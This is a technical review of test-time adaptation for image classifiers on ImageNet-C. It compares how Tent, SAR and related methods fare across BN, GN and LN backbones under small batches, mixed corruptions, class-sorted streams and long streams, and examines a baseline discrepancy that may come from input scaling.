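Most published adaptation results come from a favourable test stream. The model receives one corruption type at a time, in batches of 64 or more images with the classes shuffled, and is reset to its original weights before the next type. Under these conditions, Tent raised the severity-5 accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 with BN from 18.0% to 42.6% in experiments by Niu and colleagues. In practice, images may arrive one at a time, in a mixture of weather and lighting, or in long runs of similar objects. Changing just one of these conditions can make an adapted model far less accurate than the unadapted one, and BN, GN and LN models fail under different conditions.

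### Small batches

A BN layer that uses test statistics estimates each channel's mean and variance from the current batch. In the last stage of a ResNet-50, where the feature maps are 7 × 7, a batch of 64 images provides 3,136 values per channel, while a batch of four provides only 196. With so few images, the content of each one strongly affects the estimates.

Normalising a single image by its own statistics is worse than using a noisy estimate, because it removes how strongly each channel responds overall, which is much of what the network has learned to measure. The layer subtracts the image's own mean from every channel, so the channel's average output is always β, whatever the picture shows. Only the pattern of highs and lows within each channel survives, but the final layer works from channel averages.

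Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, tested a ResNet-50 at severity 5 with batches of different sizes. Their own method, test-time normalisation (TTN), blends stored and test statistics with a separate weight α for each channel:

mean = α · test mean + (1 − α) · training mean

variance = α · test variance + (1 − α) · training variance + α(1 − α) · (test mean − training mean)².

Schneider and colleagues' simpler blend omits the last term, which adds the variance caused by the distance between the two means. In the earlier fog example, the channel's mean moves from 2 to 5 and its variance from 4 to 1. With equal weights, the combined variance is 4.75 with this term and 2.5 without it.

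TTN learns the weights before testing, from labelled training images with altered colours. It starts with a high α in channels where these alterations strongly change the gradients of γ and β. The table gives the average errors. "Fixed blend" is the method of Schneider and colleagues, whose test weight falls from 0.33 for batches of 64 images to 0.06 for a single image.

| Method | 64 images | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
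|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Test-batch statistics only | 74.2 | 76.8 | 85.7 | 95.4 | 99.9 |
| Fixed blend | 77.9 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 91.1 |
| TTN | 72.2 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 88.5 |
| Tent | 66.6 | 72.6 | 93.4 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Tent with TTN | 71.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 81.9 | 91.0 |

Tent is almost 6 points better than TTN with batches of 64 images, level with it at 16, and more than 16 points worse at four, so a paper that tests only one batch size can give a misleading ranking. Unlike Tent, however, TTN needs labelled training data.

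Tent's affine updates help with large batches but hurt with batches of four images, where Tent is almost 8 points worse than using the test statistics alone. Waiting for more images before each update doesn't solve this. At batch size 1, Lim and colleagues collected gradients from 64 images before changing the weights, but each image had still passed through the network with poor statistics estimated from that image alone.

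The unadapted error of 93.3% is unusually high; other studies, including Niu and colleagues', report a severity-5 error of about 82% for the standard ResNet-50. This difference affects the batch size at which adaptation stops helping. In this sweep, adapting with test statistics still gave a lower error than the unadapted model with batches of four images, but Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images to match the unadapted model. The table is more reliable for comparing methods than for judging how much each one reduces error.

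GN and LN models compute the same statistics at every batch size, so batch size affects them only through the weight updates. Smaller batches mean more updates, and a learning rate chosen for 64 images would move the weights too far. At batch size 1, Niu and colleagues therefore divided Tent's learning rate by 32 for ResNets and by 64 for the ViT. They found that Tent on BN models deteriorated severely at batch sizes below eight, while the ViT remained stable. If the learning rate were kept fixed, readers could mistake instability caused by the optimiser for an effect of the ViT's normalisation layers.

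### Mixed corruptions

A large batch doesn't help if its images need different corrections. Suppose half the images in a batch are foggy, with a channel mean of 5, and the other half have a corruption that lowers the mean to −1. Each half has a variance of 1. BN computes a mean of 2 and a variance of 10 for the whole batch. After normalization, the foggy half has a mean of 0.95 and the other half has a mean of −0.95, though both should be 0. Differences within each half shrink to about a third of their proper size.

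Döbler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which re-estimating the BN statistics reduced a ResNet-50's error from 82.0% to 68.6% when the corruptions came one after another. When the 15 corruption types were shuffled together, the error was 82.5%, slightly worse than with no adaptation. Both tests used the same model and re-estimation method, so mixing the images removed the whole gain.

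Tent did much worse than this on a mixed stream. Niu and colleagues report that it reached 2.3% accuracy on ResNet-50 with BN, at severity 5 and a batch size of 64. Updating only the BN statistics would give about 17.5%, judging by an experiment quoted by Döbler and colleagues in which the unadapted model had the same error. Most of the damage therefore appears to come from Tent's weight updates, even if poor statistics make those updates worse.

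Niu and colleagues also tried larger batches. At severity 5, accuracy rose from 2.3% with 64 images to 8.3% with 256 and 16.4% with 1,024, which they take as a sign that larger batches give more accurate statistics. Fewer harmful updates could also explain the rise towards 17.5%, because they kept the learning rate fixed while the number of updates over the 750,000 images fell from about 11,700 to about 730. At severity 3, where Tent's updates help, accuracy peaked at about 49% with 256 to 512 images and then fell slightly, and they suggest that too few updates caused this fall.

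A BN model can still gain accuracy on mixed corruptions if the method restricts its updates. EATA skips images with uncertain predictions or predictions similar to earlier ones, and it penalises changes to weights that matter on clean images. On the same mixed stream, it raised the BN model's accuracy from 18.0% to 26.8% at severity 5, and from 39.7% to 52.6% at severity 3. It needs 2,000 clean images to identify which weights to protect.

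This problem may not show up on small-image benchmarks. Lim and colleagues tested a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 200, normalizing with test statistics only. The error was 14.5% with separate corruptions and 15.0% with mixed ones, compared with 18.3% without adaptation. The network's channel means may shift less from one corruption to another because the CIFAR corruptions are weaker and the network came from the AugMix study.

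### Images in class order

When classes are shuffled, each batch contains varied objects, so the batch mean mainly reflects what the images share, such as noise or fog. If a batch contains only goldfish, the images also share orange scales and fins. BN then subtracts the average response to these features along with the effect of the corruption, which removes evidence the network needs to recognise a goldfish.

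When Lim and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10-C by class and used only the test statistics, the error was 77.6% with batches of 200, against 18.3% for the unadapted network. This failure occurs without any weight updates. Larger batches don't fix it, because a batch of 200 from a sorted set of ten classes usually contains only one class. TTN's error was 35.8% with batches of 200 and 18.0% with single images, although its error is usually lower with larger batches.

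Niu and colleagues varied the class imbalance gradually. At each of 1,000 steps, they drew 100 images with one class more likely than the others, then moved on to the next class. At the extreme setting, all 100 images belong to one class, so a batch of 64 contains at most two classes. Tent's accuracy on the BN ResNet-50 was then 2.1% at severity 5 and 3.4% at severity 3. Milder corruption prevented this failure on the mixed stream, where Tent reached 41.1% at severity 3, but not on the imbalanced one.

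Class order can ruin adaptation even in Vision Transformers, which have no batch statistics to distort. Döbler and colleagues tested several methods on CLIP's ViTs, first with shuffled classes and then with each corruption's images sorted by class. ETA is EATA without its protection of important weights, and DeYO also checks whether confidence drops after it distorts the shapes in an image. The table shows the errors on ImageNet-C.

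| Method | ViT-B/16, shuffled | ViT-B/16, sorted | ViT-L/14, shuffled | ViT-L/14, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 73.8 | 73.8 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Tent | 75.4 | 93.9 | 56.1 | 53.5 |
| ETA | 69.1 | 88.4 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| SAR | 70.0 | 69.9 | 54.9 | 60.7 |
| DeYO | 71.3 | 99.7 | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| ROID | 65.7 | 58.4 | 51.4 | 41.7 |
| CMF | 66.1 | 59.3 | 50.6 | 41.8 |

DeYO's error is 99.7% on the smaller ViT but below the unadapted model's error on the larger one, so layer normalisation alone doesn't protect a model. ROID and CMF do better on sorted images than on shuffled ones. Döbler and colleagues attribute this to prior correction, which shifts predictions towards the classes that currently seem common. This is reasonable for video, where neighbouring frames often show the same object. But the extra gain comes from the order of the images, so it doesn't measure how well the model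 handles the corruption.

### Tent on three backbones

Niu and colleagues tested Tent on their two ResNet-50s and ViT-Base under all three difficult conditions. They also developed SAR, a more cautious form of entropy minimisation, for the GN and LN models. The table gives average accuracies, with batches of 64 for the sorted and mixed streams.

| Backbone and method | Severity 5: one image | Severity 5: sorted | Severity 5: mixed | Severity 3: one image | Severity 3: sorted | Severity 3: mixed |
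|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 BN, unadapted | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 39.7 | 39.8 | 39.7 |
| with Tent | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-50 GN, unadapted | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| with Tent | 21.5 | 22.0 | 13.4 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 33.1 |
| with SAR | 34.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 57.4 |
| ViT-Base LN, unadapted | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
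| with Tent | 47.7 | 47.3 | 16.5 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| with SAR | 56.3 | 58.0 | 57.1 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 70.7 |

At batch size 1 and severity 5, Tent reduces the BN model's average accuracy to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The GN model loses 9 points on average, and the ViT gains almost 18. The effect varies widely by corruption type. With Tent, the ViT reaches 42.2% on Gaussian noise and 43.3% on impulse noise, but its accuracy on shot noise falls from 6.7% to 1.0%. The GN model's accuracy falls from 33.6% to 1.4% on fog but rises from 28.4% to 49.2% on pixelation.

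Severity matters as much as the backbone. On mixed corruptions, Tent raises the ViT's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2% at severity 3 but lowers it from 29.9% to 16.5% at severity 5. Testing at only one of these severities would make Tent look either very helpful or very harmful for ViTs. The mixed stream is also 15 times as long as a single-corruption stream, and the model is not reset along the way, so the results combine the effects of mixing and length.

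Niu and colleagues conclude that GN and LN models are more stable than BN models during adaptation. This holds for single-image batches and class-sorted streams, where Tent almost always destroys the BN model's accuracy, but not in general. On the ordinary stream of severity-5 Gaussian noise, with shuffled classes and batches of 64, they found that Tent worked well on the BN model but left the GN model worse than it was without adaptation. On the mixed stream at severity 3, Tent raised the BN model's accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered the GN model's by 20.9.

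The ViT's better results don't show that LN is the stabilising factor, because its architecture and training also differ from those of the ResNets. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on the class-sorted stream with a ConvNeXt, which has LN too. At severity 3, its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.5%. At severity 5, it fell from 47.7% to 29.4% while the ViT's rose from 29.9% to 47.3%, so two networks with LN can respond to the same method in opposite ways. The ConvNeXt gained 29 points on pixelation but dropped to 1.5% on elastic transformation. Comparing the two networks doesn't isolate the effect of attention either, because the ConvNeXt started almost 18 points higher.

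### How a model collapses

To find out what goes wrong in GN models, Niu and colleagues recorded the predictions and gradients of ResNet-50 while Tent adapted it to Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the predictions remained varied and the gradients stayed within a steady range. At severity 5, the model eventually gave nearly every image the same label, a failure called collapse. The gradients grew suddenly as collapse began, then shrank almost to zero.

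The entropy formula explains the final fall. Tent changes each class score in proportion to p(c) · [log p(c) + H], where H is the entropy. If the model gives one class a probability of 1, H and that class's log p(c) are both 0, and p(c) is 0 for every other class, so none of the scores change. The model then has the lowest possible loss while being wrong about almost every image, and entropy minimisation cannot correct it.

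The earlier spike suggests that a few images with very large gradients push the model towards this state. Severe corruption makes such a push more likely to do harm, because Tent then reinforces more wrong predictions. But the outcome depends on more than starting accuracy. On the class-sorted stream, Tent raised the ViT's accuracy from 9.4% to 32.7% on Gaussian noise but lowered it from 26.3% to 12.0% on frost.

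Niu and colleagues tried to prevent collapse in the ViT on shot noise with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. The model learned very little with a strict limit and still collapsed with a looser one. They also point out that gradient sizes differ between models and corruptions, so a limit chosen for one test may not suit another.

### SAR's safeguards

SAR stands for sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation. It begins by ignoring images with high entropy, since these include many of those with large gradients. The limit is

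0.4 × ln 1,000 ≈ 2.76.

SAR learns only from images for which the model's prediction has lower entropy than an even split among about 16 classes. When the GN model adapted to severity-5 Gaussian noise, 12,710 of the 50,000 images passed this filter.

Some images with low entropy also produce large gradients. SAR therefore looks for weights around which the entropy changes little, known as a flat minimum, so that a bad update does less damage. Write Θ for the weights that SAR may change and E for the entropy. Instead of E(Θ), it minimises

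max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of E(Θ + ε),

the highest entropy within a distance ρ = 0.05 of the current weights. Finding this maximum exactly would take too long, so SAR approximates it in two steps. It computes the gradient g of the entropy and moves the weights temporarily by ρ · g/‖g‖, the direction in which entropy rises fastest. It then computes a second gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights.

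As a last safeguard, SAR keeps a running average of the entropy, in which the newest value counts for 10%, and restores the model's original weights if the average drops below 0.2. An average that low on badly damaged images suggests that the model has become confident because it has collapsed.

Niu and colleagues added these parts one at a time on the class-sorted stream at severity 5.

| Method | ResNet-50 GN | ViT-Base LN |
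|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | 24.6 | 47.6 |
| with the entropy filter | 31.7 | 53.1 |
| with the flat-minimum step as well | 37.0 | 54.5 |
| with resets as well | 37.0 | 58.2 |

The two backbones benefit from different parts of the method. The flat-minimum step raises the GN model's accuracy on fog from 2.4% to 49.3%, while resets make no difference to its average. On the ViT, resets raise accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1% on snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on frost. Resets alone would not have been enough for the GN model, since adding them to Tent raised its average only from 22.0% to 26.1%, below the unadapted model's 30.6%.

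SAR also freezes the affine parameters of the normalisation layers in the last stage of the ResNet and the last three blocks of the ViT, whereas Tent updates them in every normalisation layer. This may explain part of SAR's advantage. On mixed severity-5 corruptions, the GN model reached 33.5% accuracy with plain entropy minimisation in the SAR experiments, but 13.4% with the ordinary version of Tent. If the frozen layers account for the difference, they contribute more on this stream than SAR's other safeguards, which together add less than 5 points.

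SAR improves every average in the larger table, but it lowers accuracy on some corruptions. On the class-sorted stream at severity 5, the GN model's accuracy fell from 40.4% to 23.9% on snow and from 18.7% to 7.1% on elastic transformation. The ViT's results on shot noise and snow had a standard deviation of about 7 points between runs. At batch size 1, EATA did better than SAR on the GN model (36.5% against 34.5%), although it had access to the 2,000 clean images.

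The study gives no SAR results for BN, so it compares backbones using a stronger method on GN and LN and weaker ones on BN. It doesn't show how much SAR's safeguards could help a BN model.

### Long streams and resets

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, ran SAR on the BN ResNet-50 with the severity-5 corruptions one after another and no scheduled reset between them. SAR raised accuracy from 18.2% to 31.7%. The GN model reached 31.4% with SAR, less than a point above its unadapted accuracy in the study by Niu and colleagues. On this stream, the BN model gained far more from SAR and ended up level with the GN model.

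Tent reached 9.6% on the same stream with BN, about half the unadapted accuracy. Niu and colleagues had measured 42.6% for Tent with the same architecture and batch size when the model adapted to each corruption separately. The studies may differ in other details, but the 33-point gap suggests that much of Tent's success depends on resetting the model to its original weights. A researcher can do this between ImageNet-C folders, but a camera in changing weather receives no signal that one condition has ended and another has begun.

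Methods that filter images can also fail over a long stream. SoTTA, which learns only from confident predictions, reached 6.8% in the same experiment. OSTTA, which skips images on which the model's confidence has dropped during adaptation, reached 40.6%. High confidence is a poor test of reliability once a model has started to drift, because entropy minimisation also raises confidence in wrong answers.

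Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) studied much longer streams in *RDumb*. Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), keeps changing the corruption to measure how methods perform after prolonged adaptation. All but one of the published methods they tested eventually performed worse than the unadapted model, including some designed to prevent collapse. Their baseline, also called RDumb, restores the original weights at regular intervals, and it matched or beat the more elaborate methods. A new method for long streams should therefore beat an existing method with periodic resets, which is a harder test than beating Tent without resets.

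A reset also discards what the model has usefully learned about the current corruption. SAR resets only when entropy falls below a threshold, while RDumb resets at fixed intervals. Because RDumb's resets don't depend on detecting collapse, they also limit gradual damage that never lowers entropy enough to trigger a reset in SAR.

Limiting drift doesn't protect a BN model from small batches. CoTTA limits drift by learning from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the model, and by randomly restoring some of the original weights. On CIFAR-10-C with successive corruptions, Lim and colleagues measured its error at 12.5% with batches of 200 but 45.7% with batches of four. The unadapted model's error was 18.3%.

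### Methods that treat each image separately

MEMO makes 64 altered copies of each image, adjusts the model until its average prediction over the copies is more confident, classifies the image and then restores the weights. Because it starts afresh with every image, it can't collapse gradually, and the order of the images doesn't affect it. Niu and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy on all three difficult streams, about 24% for the BN ResNet-50, 31% for the GN version and 39% for the ViT at severity 5. MEMO improves the ViT's accuracy by 9 points, but SAR raises it to between 56% and 58% because SAR can learn from earlier images.

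DDA leaves the classifier unchanged and uses an image-generating diffusion model to make each test image look more like the training images. It raised the BN model's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 2.2% to 32.2% but lowered it on fog from 24.6% to 17.2%. Niu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the diffusion model having been trained to remove noise. On the BN model, DDA's average of about 27% is the best of the tested methods on all three streams at severity 5, but on the ViT it is worse than MEMO.

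Altered copies of a test image can also give BN a batch. In test-time training (TTT), a network learns a second task that needs no labels, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated, and trains on that task with each test image. Niu and colleagues used 20 copies per image. On severity-5 Gaussian noise, with one test image at a time, TTT raised the accuracy of the BN ResNet-50 from about 2% to 21.2% and that of the GN version from about 18% to 40.9%. With Tent at batch size 1, BN was no better than guessing, so BN's trouble with single images depends on how a method forms its batches. TTT was much less consistent on the ViT, whose results changed considerably with the order of the images.

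Averaging over altered copies of an image may help less when the image is corrupted, because the copies are corrupted too. Döbler and colleagues averaged CLIP's image features over the most confident of 64 altered copies. This reduced the ViT-B/16's error on ImageNet-A from 49.9% to 37.3%, but its error on ImageNet-C rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.4%. Cropping can remove a distracting background, but it can't remove noise or fog that covers the whole image.

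### Clean images and unknown classes

Re-estimating the BN statistics lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, as it does on ImageNet-V2. Lim and colleagues found that it raised the error from 4.9% to 6.4% with batches of 200, and to 17.7% with batches of four. TTN's errors at those batch sizes were 4.9% and 7.3%. Testing on ImageNet-C alone misses this effect, because all its images are corrupted. The effect matters for a camera that usually works in clear weather, because fewer mistakes on rare foggy days may not make up for more mistakes on the rest.

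The usual test also includes only objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Li and Shelhamer added objects from outside those classes by mixing ImageNet-C with corrupted images from ImageNet-O. They ran SAR on three backbones and varied the share of these unknown objects in each batch. The table gives accuracy on the known classes.

| Backbone | 25% unknown | 50% unknown | 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
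| ResNet-50 BN | 29.6 | 26.3 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50 GN | 35.3 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| ViT-B/16 LN | 54.4 | 53.7 | 55.6 |

The BN model loses 11 points as the share of unknown objects rises, the GN model loses less than 7, and the ViT stays about the same. Li and Shelhamer call LN the most stable in their results but name GN in their conclusion. These accuracies support LN, or at least this ViT. Small differences may be unreliable, since another of their tables lists 31.0% instead of 26.3% for the BN model with half the images unknown.

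BN is only part of the reason for the large fall. Li and Shelhamer also replaced the BN model's usual output, which spreads a total probability of 1 over the classes, with a separate probability for each class. SAR's accuracy then fell only from 26.2% to 24.9% as the unknown share rose from 25% to 75%. With OSTTA and the usual output, the BN model reached 35.0% at the highest share, more than the GN model with SAR. Here too, the adaptation method can reverse the ranking of the normalisation layers.

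Accuracy on known classes also doesn't measure whether the model can tell that an object is unfamiliar. Li and Shelhamer measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known image gets a more confident prediction than a randomly chosen unknown one. A value of 50% means confidence doesn't distinguish them. With half the images unknown, SAR's AUROC was 41.1% on BN, 51.7% on GN and 68.5% on the ViT. The BN model scored 43.5% without adaptation, so its poor result comes mostly from the checkpoint rather than from SAR.

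## Different starting points and tuning across backbones

Niu and colleagues tested SAR on three backbones. Before any adaptation, the GN ResNet and the ViT both had an average accuracy of about 30% at severity 5, and the BN ResNet had 18%. The checkpoints were trained very differently as well as having different normalisation, so the gap between the two ResNets may not be due to GN. Other researchers have measured much higher unadapted accuracies for what appears to be the same ViT, so it may not start level with the GN ResNet.

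### How the three checkpoints differ

Niu and colleagues give the address of each weights file, and the file names include many details of the training. The BN model is torchvision's original ResNet-50, which was trained with a short recipe and light augmentation and has a clean accuracy of about 76%. The GN model comes from a timm release labelled "rsb", for *ResNet strikes back*. Its file name includes "a1", Wightman and colleagues' name for their 600-pass recipe with heavy augmentation, and the suffix "h2", which marks some variant of that recipe.

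The 600-pass recipe gave a clean accuracy of 80.4% with BN. Wu and He found GN half a percentage point less accurate than BN under identical training, so the GN checkpoint's clean accuracy is probably near 80%.

| Backbone | Library | Training | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BN | torchvision | ImageNet only, short and light recipe | 39.7 | 18.0 |
| ResNet-50, GN | timm | ImageNet only, long and heavy recipe | 54.0 | 30.6 |
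| ViT-Base, LN | timm | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 53.8 | 29.9 |

The GN model's 12.6-point lead over the BN model at severity 5 therefore reflects differences in both normalization and training recipe, and the recipe may well contribute more. For ResNet-50, GN lowered the mCE by 4.3 points in the comparison by Schneider and colleagues, while a modern recipe lowered it by about 10 points, more than twice as much, in the results of Yang and colleagues. These scores cover all severities, so they can't be used to calculate the recipe's share of the 12.6 points.

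The lead also varies widely across corruptions. It is 31 points on contrast, about 24 on snow and frost, and 21 on JPEG compression, but less than 2.5 on defocus blur, glass blur, zoom blur and elastic transformation. GN could explain the lead on contrast, because it rescales each image by that image's own statistics, but so could heavy augmentation, which commonly includes contrast changes. JPEG compression barely alters an image's overall brightness or contrast, so GN has no obvious advantage there, and the lead looks more like an effect of training.

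According to its file name, the ViT was pretrained for 300 epochs on ImageNet-21K with medium augmentation, then fine-tuned for 20,000 steps on ImageNet. Neither ResNet had any extra data. It is odd that the ViT starts slightly below the GN ResNet, given how much this pretraining helped ViT-B/16 in Tang's study.

### Four baselines for ViT-B/16

The 29.9% looks even odder beside other measurements. Kojima and colleagues tested two ViT-B/16 checkpoints in the same pipeline at severity 5. An ordinary checkpoint reached 38.1% accuracy, and one from the AugReg family reached 51.0%.

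A fourth figure comes from Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*. Their method, FOA, leaves the model's weights alone and adapts a ViT by searching for a few extra input tokens. Their unadapted ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 55.5% at severity 5 and 85.17% on clean images. (Shuaicheng Niu is the first author of both papers, so the names of the methods, SAR and FOA, are the easiest way to tell the two studies apart.)

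Different weights explain the gap between Kojima's two models, but they don't so easily explain the gap between 29.9% and 55.5%, because the FOA and SAR studies give the same AugReg weights file. The corrupted images can't be the whole explanation either, because the two studies also differ on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, where the unadapted ViT scores 43.1% in the SAR study and 59.5% in the FOA study.

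The remaining possibilities are differences in how the images were prepared, or a mismatch between the file named in a paper and the weights the code loaded. A mismatch is realistic because timm offers several sets of weights for ViT-B/16, and a script that requests the model by its general name may load different weights after a library update.

### Input scaling

Before an image enters a network, the test code shifts and scales its colour values:

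scaled value = (x − m) / s.

*Adapters Strike Back* (Steitz and Roth, 2024) describes two common choices of m and s. ImageNet scaling uses the mean and standard deviation of the ImageNet photographs, which are 0.485 and 0.229 for red, with similar values for green and blue. The other choice, often called Inception scaling, sets both to 0.5, so every value falls between −1 and 1. A network should be evaluated with the same scaling used in its training.

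Suppose a ViT was trained with Inception scaling, as is usual for this family of checkpoints, but the test code applies ImageNet scaling. An image value x then enters the network as though the photograph had contained

x′ = 0.5 + 0.5 · (x − m) / s.

A script that applied ImageNet scaling to every model would suit the two ResNets but give the ViT pictures with more than twice the normal contrast. In the red channel, the scaling would multiply differences between pixel values by 0.5/0.229, or about 2.2. On the original 0-to-1 scale, black would be equivalent to −0.56 and white to 1.62, although no training photograph contained values outside that range.

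If this had happened in the SAR study, it should have lowered accuracy more on some corruptions than on others. Heavy noise pushes many pixel values to 0 or 1, and snow pushes many towards 1, so stretching would carry these images furthest outside the range seen in training. Accuracy should have dropped least on the contrast corruption, because stretching partly undoes it. At severity 5, this corruption keeps 5% of the original contrast, and stretching would raise that to 11%, slightly more than severity 4 normally leaves.

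The unadapted accuracies from the two studies fit this pattern.

| Corruption type, severity 5 | ViT in the SAR study | ViT in the FOA study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 9.4 | 56.8 | 47.4 |
| Shot noise | 6.7 | 56.8 | 50.1 |
| Impulse noise | 8.3 | 57.5 | 49.2 |
| Snow | 15.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Frost | 26.3 | 62.5 | 36.2 |
| Brightness | 54.7 | 77.7 | 23.0 |
| Fog | 47.4 | 65.7 | 18.3 |
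| Glass blur | 23.4 | 35.6 | 12.2 |
| Contrast | 43.9 | 32.6 | −11.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 29.9 | 55.5 | 25.6 |

The weaker baseline is ahead on only one of the 15 corruption types, contrast, where it leads by 11 points. A checkpoint that was worse in general would probably not have such a large lead there.

At severity 3, the SAR study lists 74.9% accuracy for the ViT on images that have lost 80% of their contrast, and 69.3% on brightened images. Both ResNets did better on the brightened images, as one would expect. The ViT's opposite result is another hint that its input may have had too much contrast.

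This evidence is circumstantial, so the cause of the 25.6-point gap remains unproven. Neither study reports its input scaling, and a different checkpoint could also be strong on noise and weak on contrast. Both causes may have contributed. There also seems to be a second, smaller disagreement among the better baselines, because Kojima's AugReg model nearly matches the FOA model on zoom blur (44.7% against 44.8%) but is 10 points behind on Gaussian noise.

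A study on a different task gives some measure of the damage. Steitz and Roth adapted a ViT-B/16 to the 19 small datasets of VTAB, each with 1,000 labelled images for training and validation, and found that several earlier studies had used unsuitable scaling. Visual prompt tuning, which trains extra tokens and leaves the rest of the network frozen, had a published average accuracy of 72.0%, and their rerun reached 76.4%. They also changed the optimiser and stopped tuning the learning rate for each dataset, so the 4.4-point gain can't all be attributed to the scaling.

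Their explanation also applies to test-time adaptation. A method that can change only a few parameters must first use them to compensate for the wrong input, which leaves less capacity for the task. In their experiments, the labels helped with this compensation. An unadapted model on ImageNet-C can't compensate at all, so its loss could be much larger.

### Why a scaling error would hurt a ViT more than an adapted BN model

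In a ResNet-50, the first convolution feeds a BN layer. Suppose the wrong scaling turns every input value x into ax + b. A convolution with weights w then computes

Σ w(ax + b) = a · Σ wx + b · Σ w.

If the BN layer uses test statistics, it subtracts the mean, which removes b · Σ w, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes a. The error therefore vanishes in the first layer, apart from small effects at the image border, whereas stored statistics would leave it in place. Removing the error this way requires a to be the same for all three colours, which is nearly true here (2.18, 2.23 and 2.22).

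LN can't completely remove a preprocessing error in a ViT, because the position embeddings don't scale with the pixel values. The error would lower the ViT's score before adaptation and persist until the weights adjusted to it, while a BN model that re-estimated its statistics would hardly be affected.

The same cancellation helps test whether wrong scaling explains Lim and colleagues' unusually high unadapted error for ResNet-50 (93.3% against the usual 82.0%). If scaling were the only cause, the gap should almost disappear once BN used test statistics. The gap shrinks but remains, with an error of 74.2% in Lim and colleagues' experiments with batches of 64 and 68.6% in the experiment that Döbler and colleagues quote. With Tent, Lim and colleagues measured 66.6%, against 57.4% in the SAR study. Some other difference, perhaps in the weights or the images, must have contributed.

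### What a gain is worth

On the SAR study's class-ordered stream at severity 5, the ViT gained more than four times as many points from SAR as the GN ResNet did. The comparison seems fair because their starting scores are almost equal.

The FOA study also ran SAR on a class-ordered stream, but with a stronger ViT baseline. The table also shows the share of errors that adaptation removed, which is the accuracy gain divided by the unadapted error. The third row is a calculation that keeps the SAR study's final accuracy and changes only the starting accuracy.

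| Model | Unadapted | With SAR | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 GN, SAR study | 30.6 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 9.5% |
| ViT-B/16, SAR study | 29.9 | 58.0 | 28.1 | 40.1% |
| ViT-B/16, same result from the higher start | 55.5 | 58.0 | 2.5 | 5.6% |
| ViT-B/16, FOA study | 55.5 | 60.8 | 5.3 | 11.9% |

The two ViTs start 25.6 points apart and finish within 3 points. The ViT with the higher baseline gains fewer points than the GN ResNet but removes a slightly larger share of its errors, so which model improves more depends on the measure. If wrong scaling did lower the first baseline, most of the 28-point gain came from correcting the input and isn't evidence that LN or attention adapts well.

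The results of other methods also depend on the starting point. MEMO raised the ViT's accuracy by 9.2 points in the SAR study and by 1.7 points in the FOA study. With mixed corruptions, Tent lowered the ViT's accuracy from 29.9% to 16.5% in the SAR study but raised it from 55.5% to 56.9% in the FOA study.

The corruption types on which Tent fails also change. In the SAR study, Tent did badly on the ViT with shot noise, snow and frost. In the FOA study, its clear failure was on fog, where accuracy dropped from 65.7% to 2.3%. On the ordinary stream in that study, SAR averaged 62.7% and Tent 59.6%. Without fog, Tent would have led by about 1.5 points (63.7% against 62.2%). SAR's better average therefore comes from a single corruption type, though SAR is still the safer method because it is designed to avoid such failures.

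Kojima and colleagues adapted 12 checkpoints with one method, class-conditional feature alignment (CFA), which makes it easier to see how gains vary with the starting point. The table gives the severity-5 errors for eight of the checkpoints. BeiT is the predecessor of BEiT-v2.

| Backbone | Unadapted error | Error with CFA | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 23.2 | 28% |
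| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.3 | 52.4 | 20.9 | 29% |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.9 | 43.9 | 18.0 | 29% |
| DeiT-S | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 | 23% |
| DeiT-B | 52.9 | 39.9 | 13.0 | 25% |
| ViT-B/16 AugReg | 49.0 | 37.6 | 11.4 | 23% |
| ViT-L/16 AugReg | 39.1 | 32.1 | 7.0 | 18% |
| BeiT-L/16 | 35.9 | 26.0 | 9.9 | 28% |

ResNet-50 gains more than three times as many percentage points as the large AugReg ViT, mostly because it started with more errors. The share of errors removed varies much less, from 18% to 29%, and does not clearly differ between convolutional networks and Transformers.

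The share of errors removed is also an imperfect measure because it assumes that every error can be removed, and some severity-5 images no longer show their object. Suppose 20% of the images are beyond recovery. A model whose error falls from 30% to 25% has removed a sixth of its errors, but half of those it could have removed. For a model whose error falls from 80% to 70%, the shares are an eighth and a sixth. Nobody knows the limit for ImageNet-C, so it makes sense to report the unadapted and adapted accuracies alongside any measure of gain.

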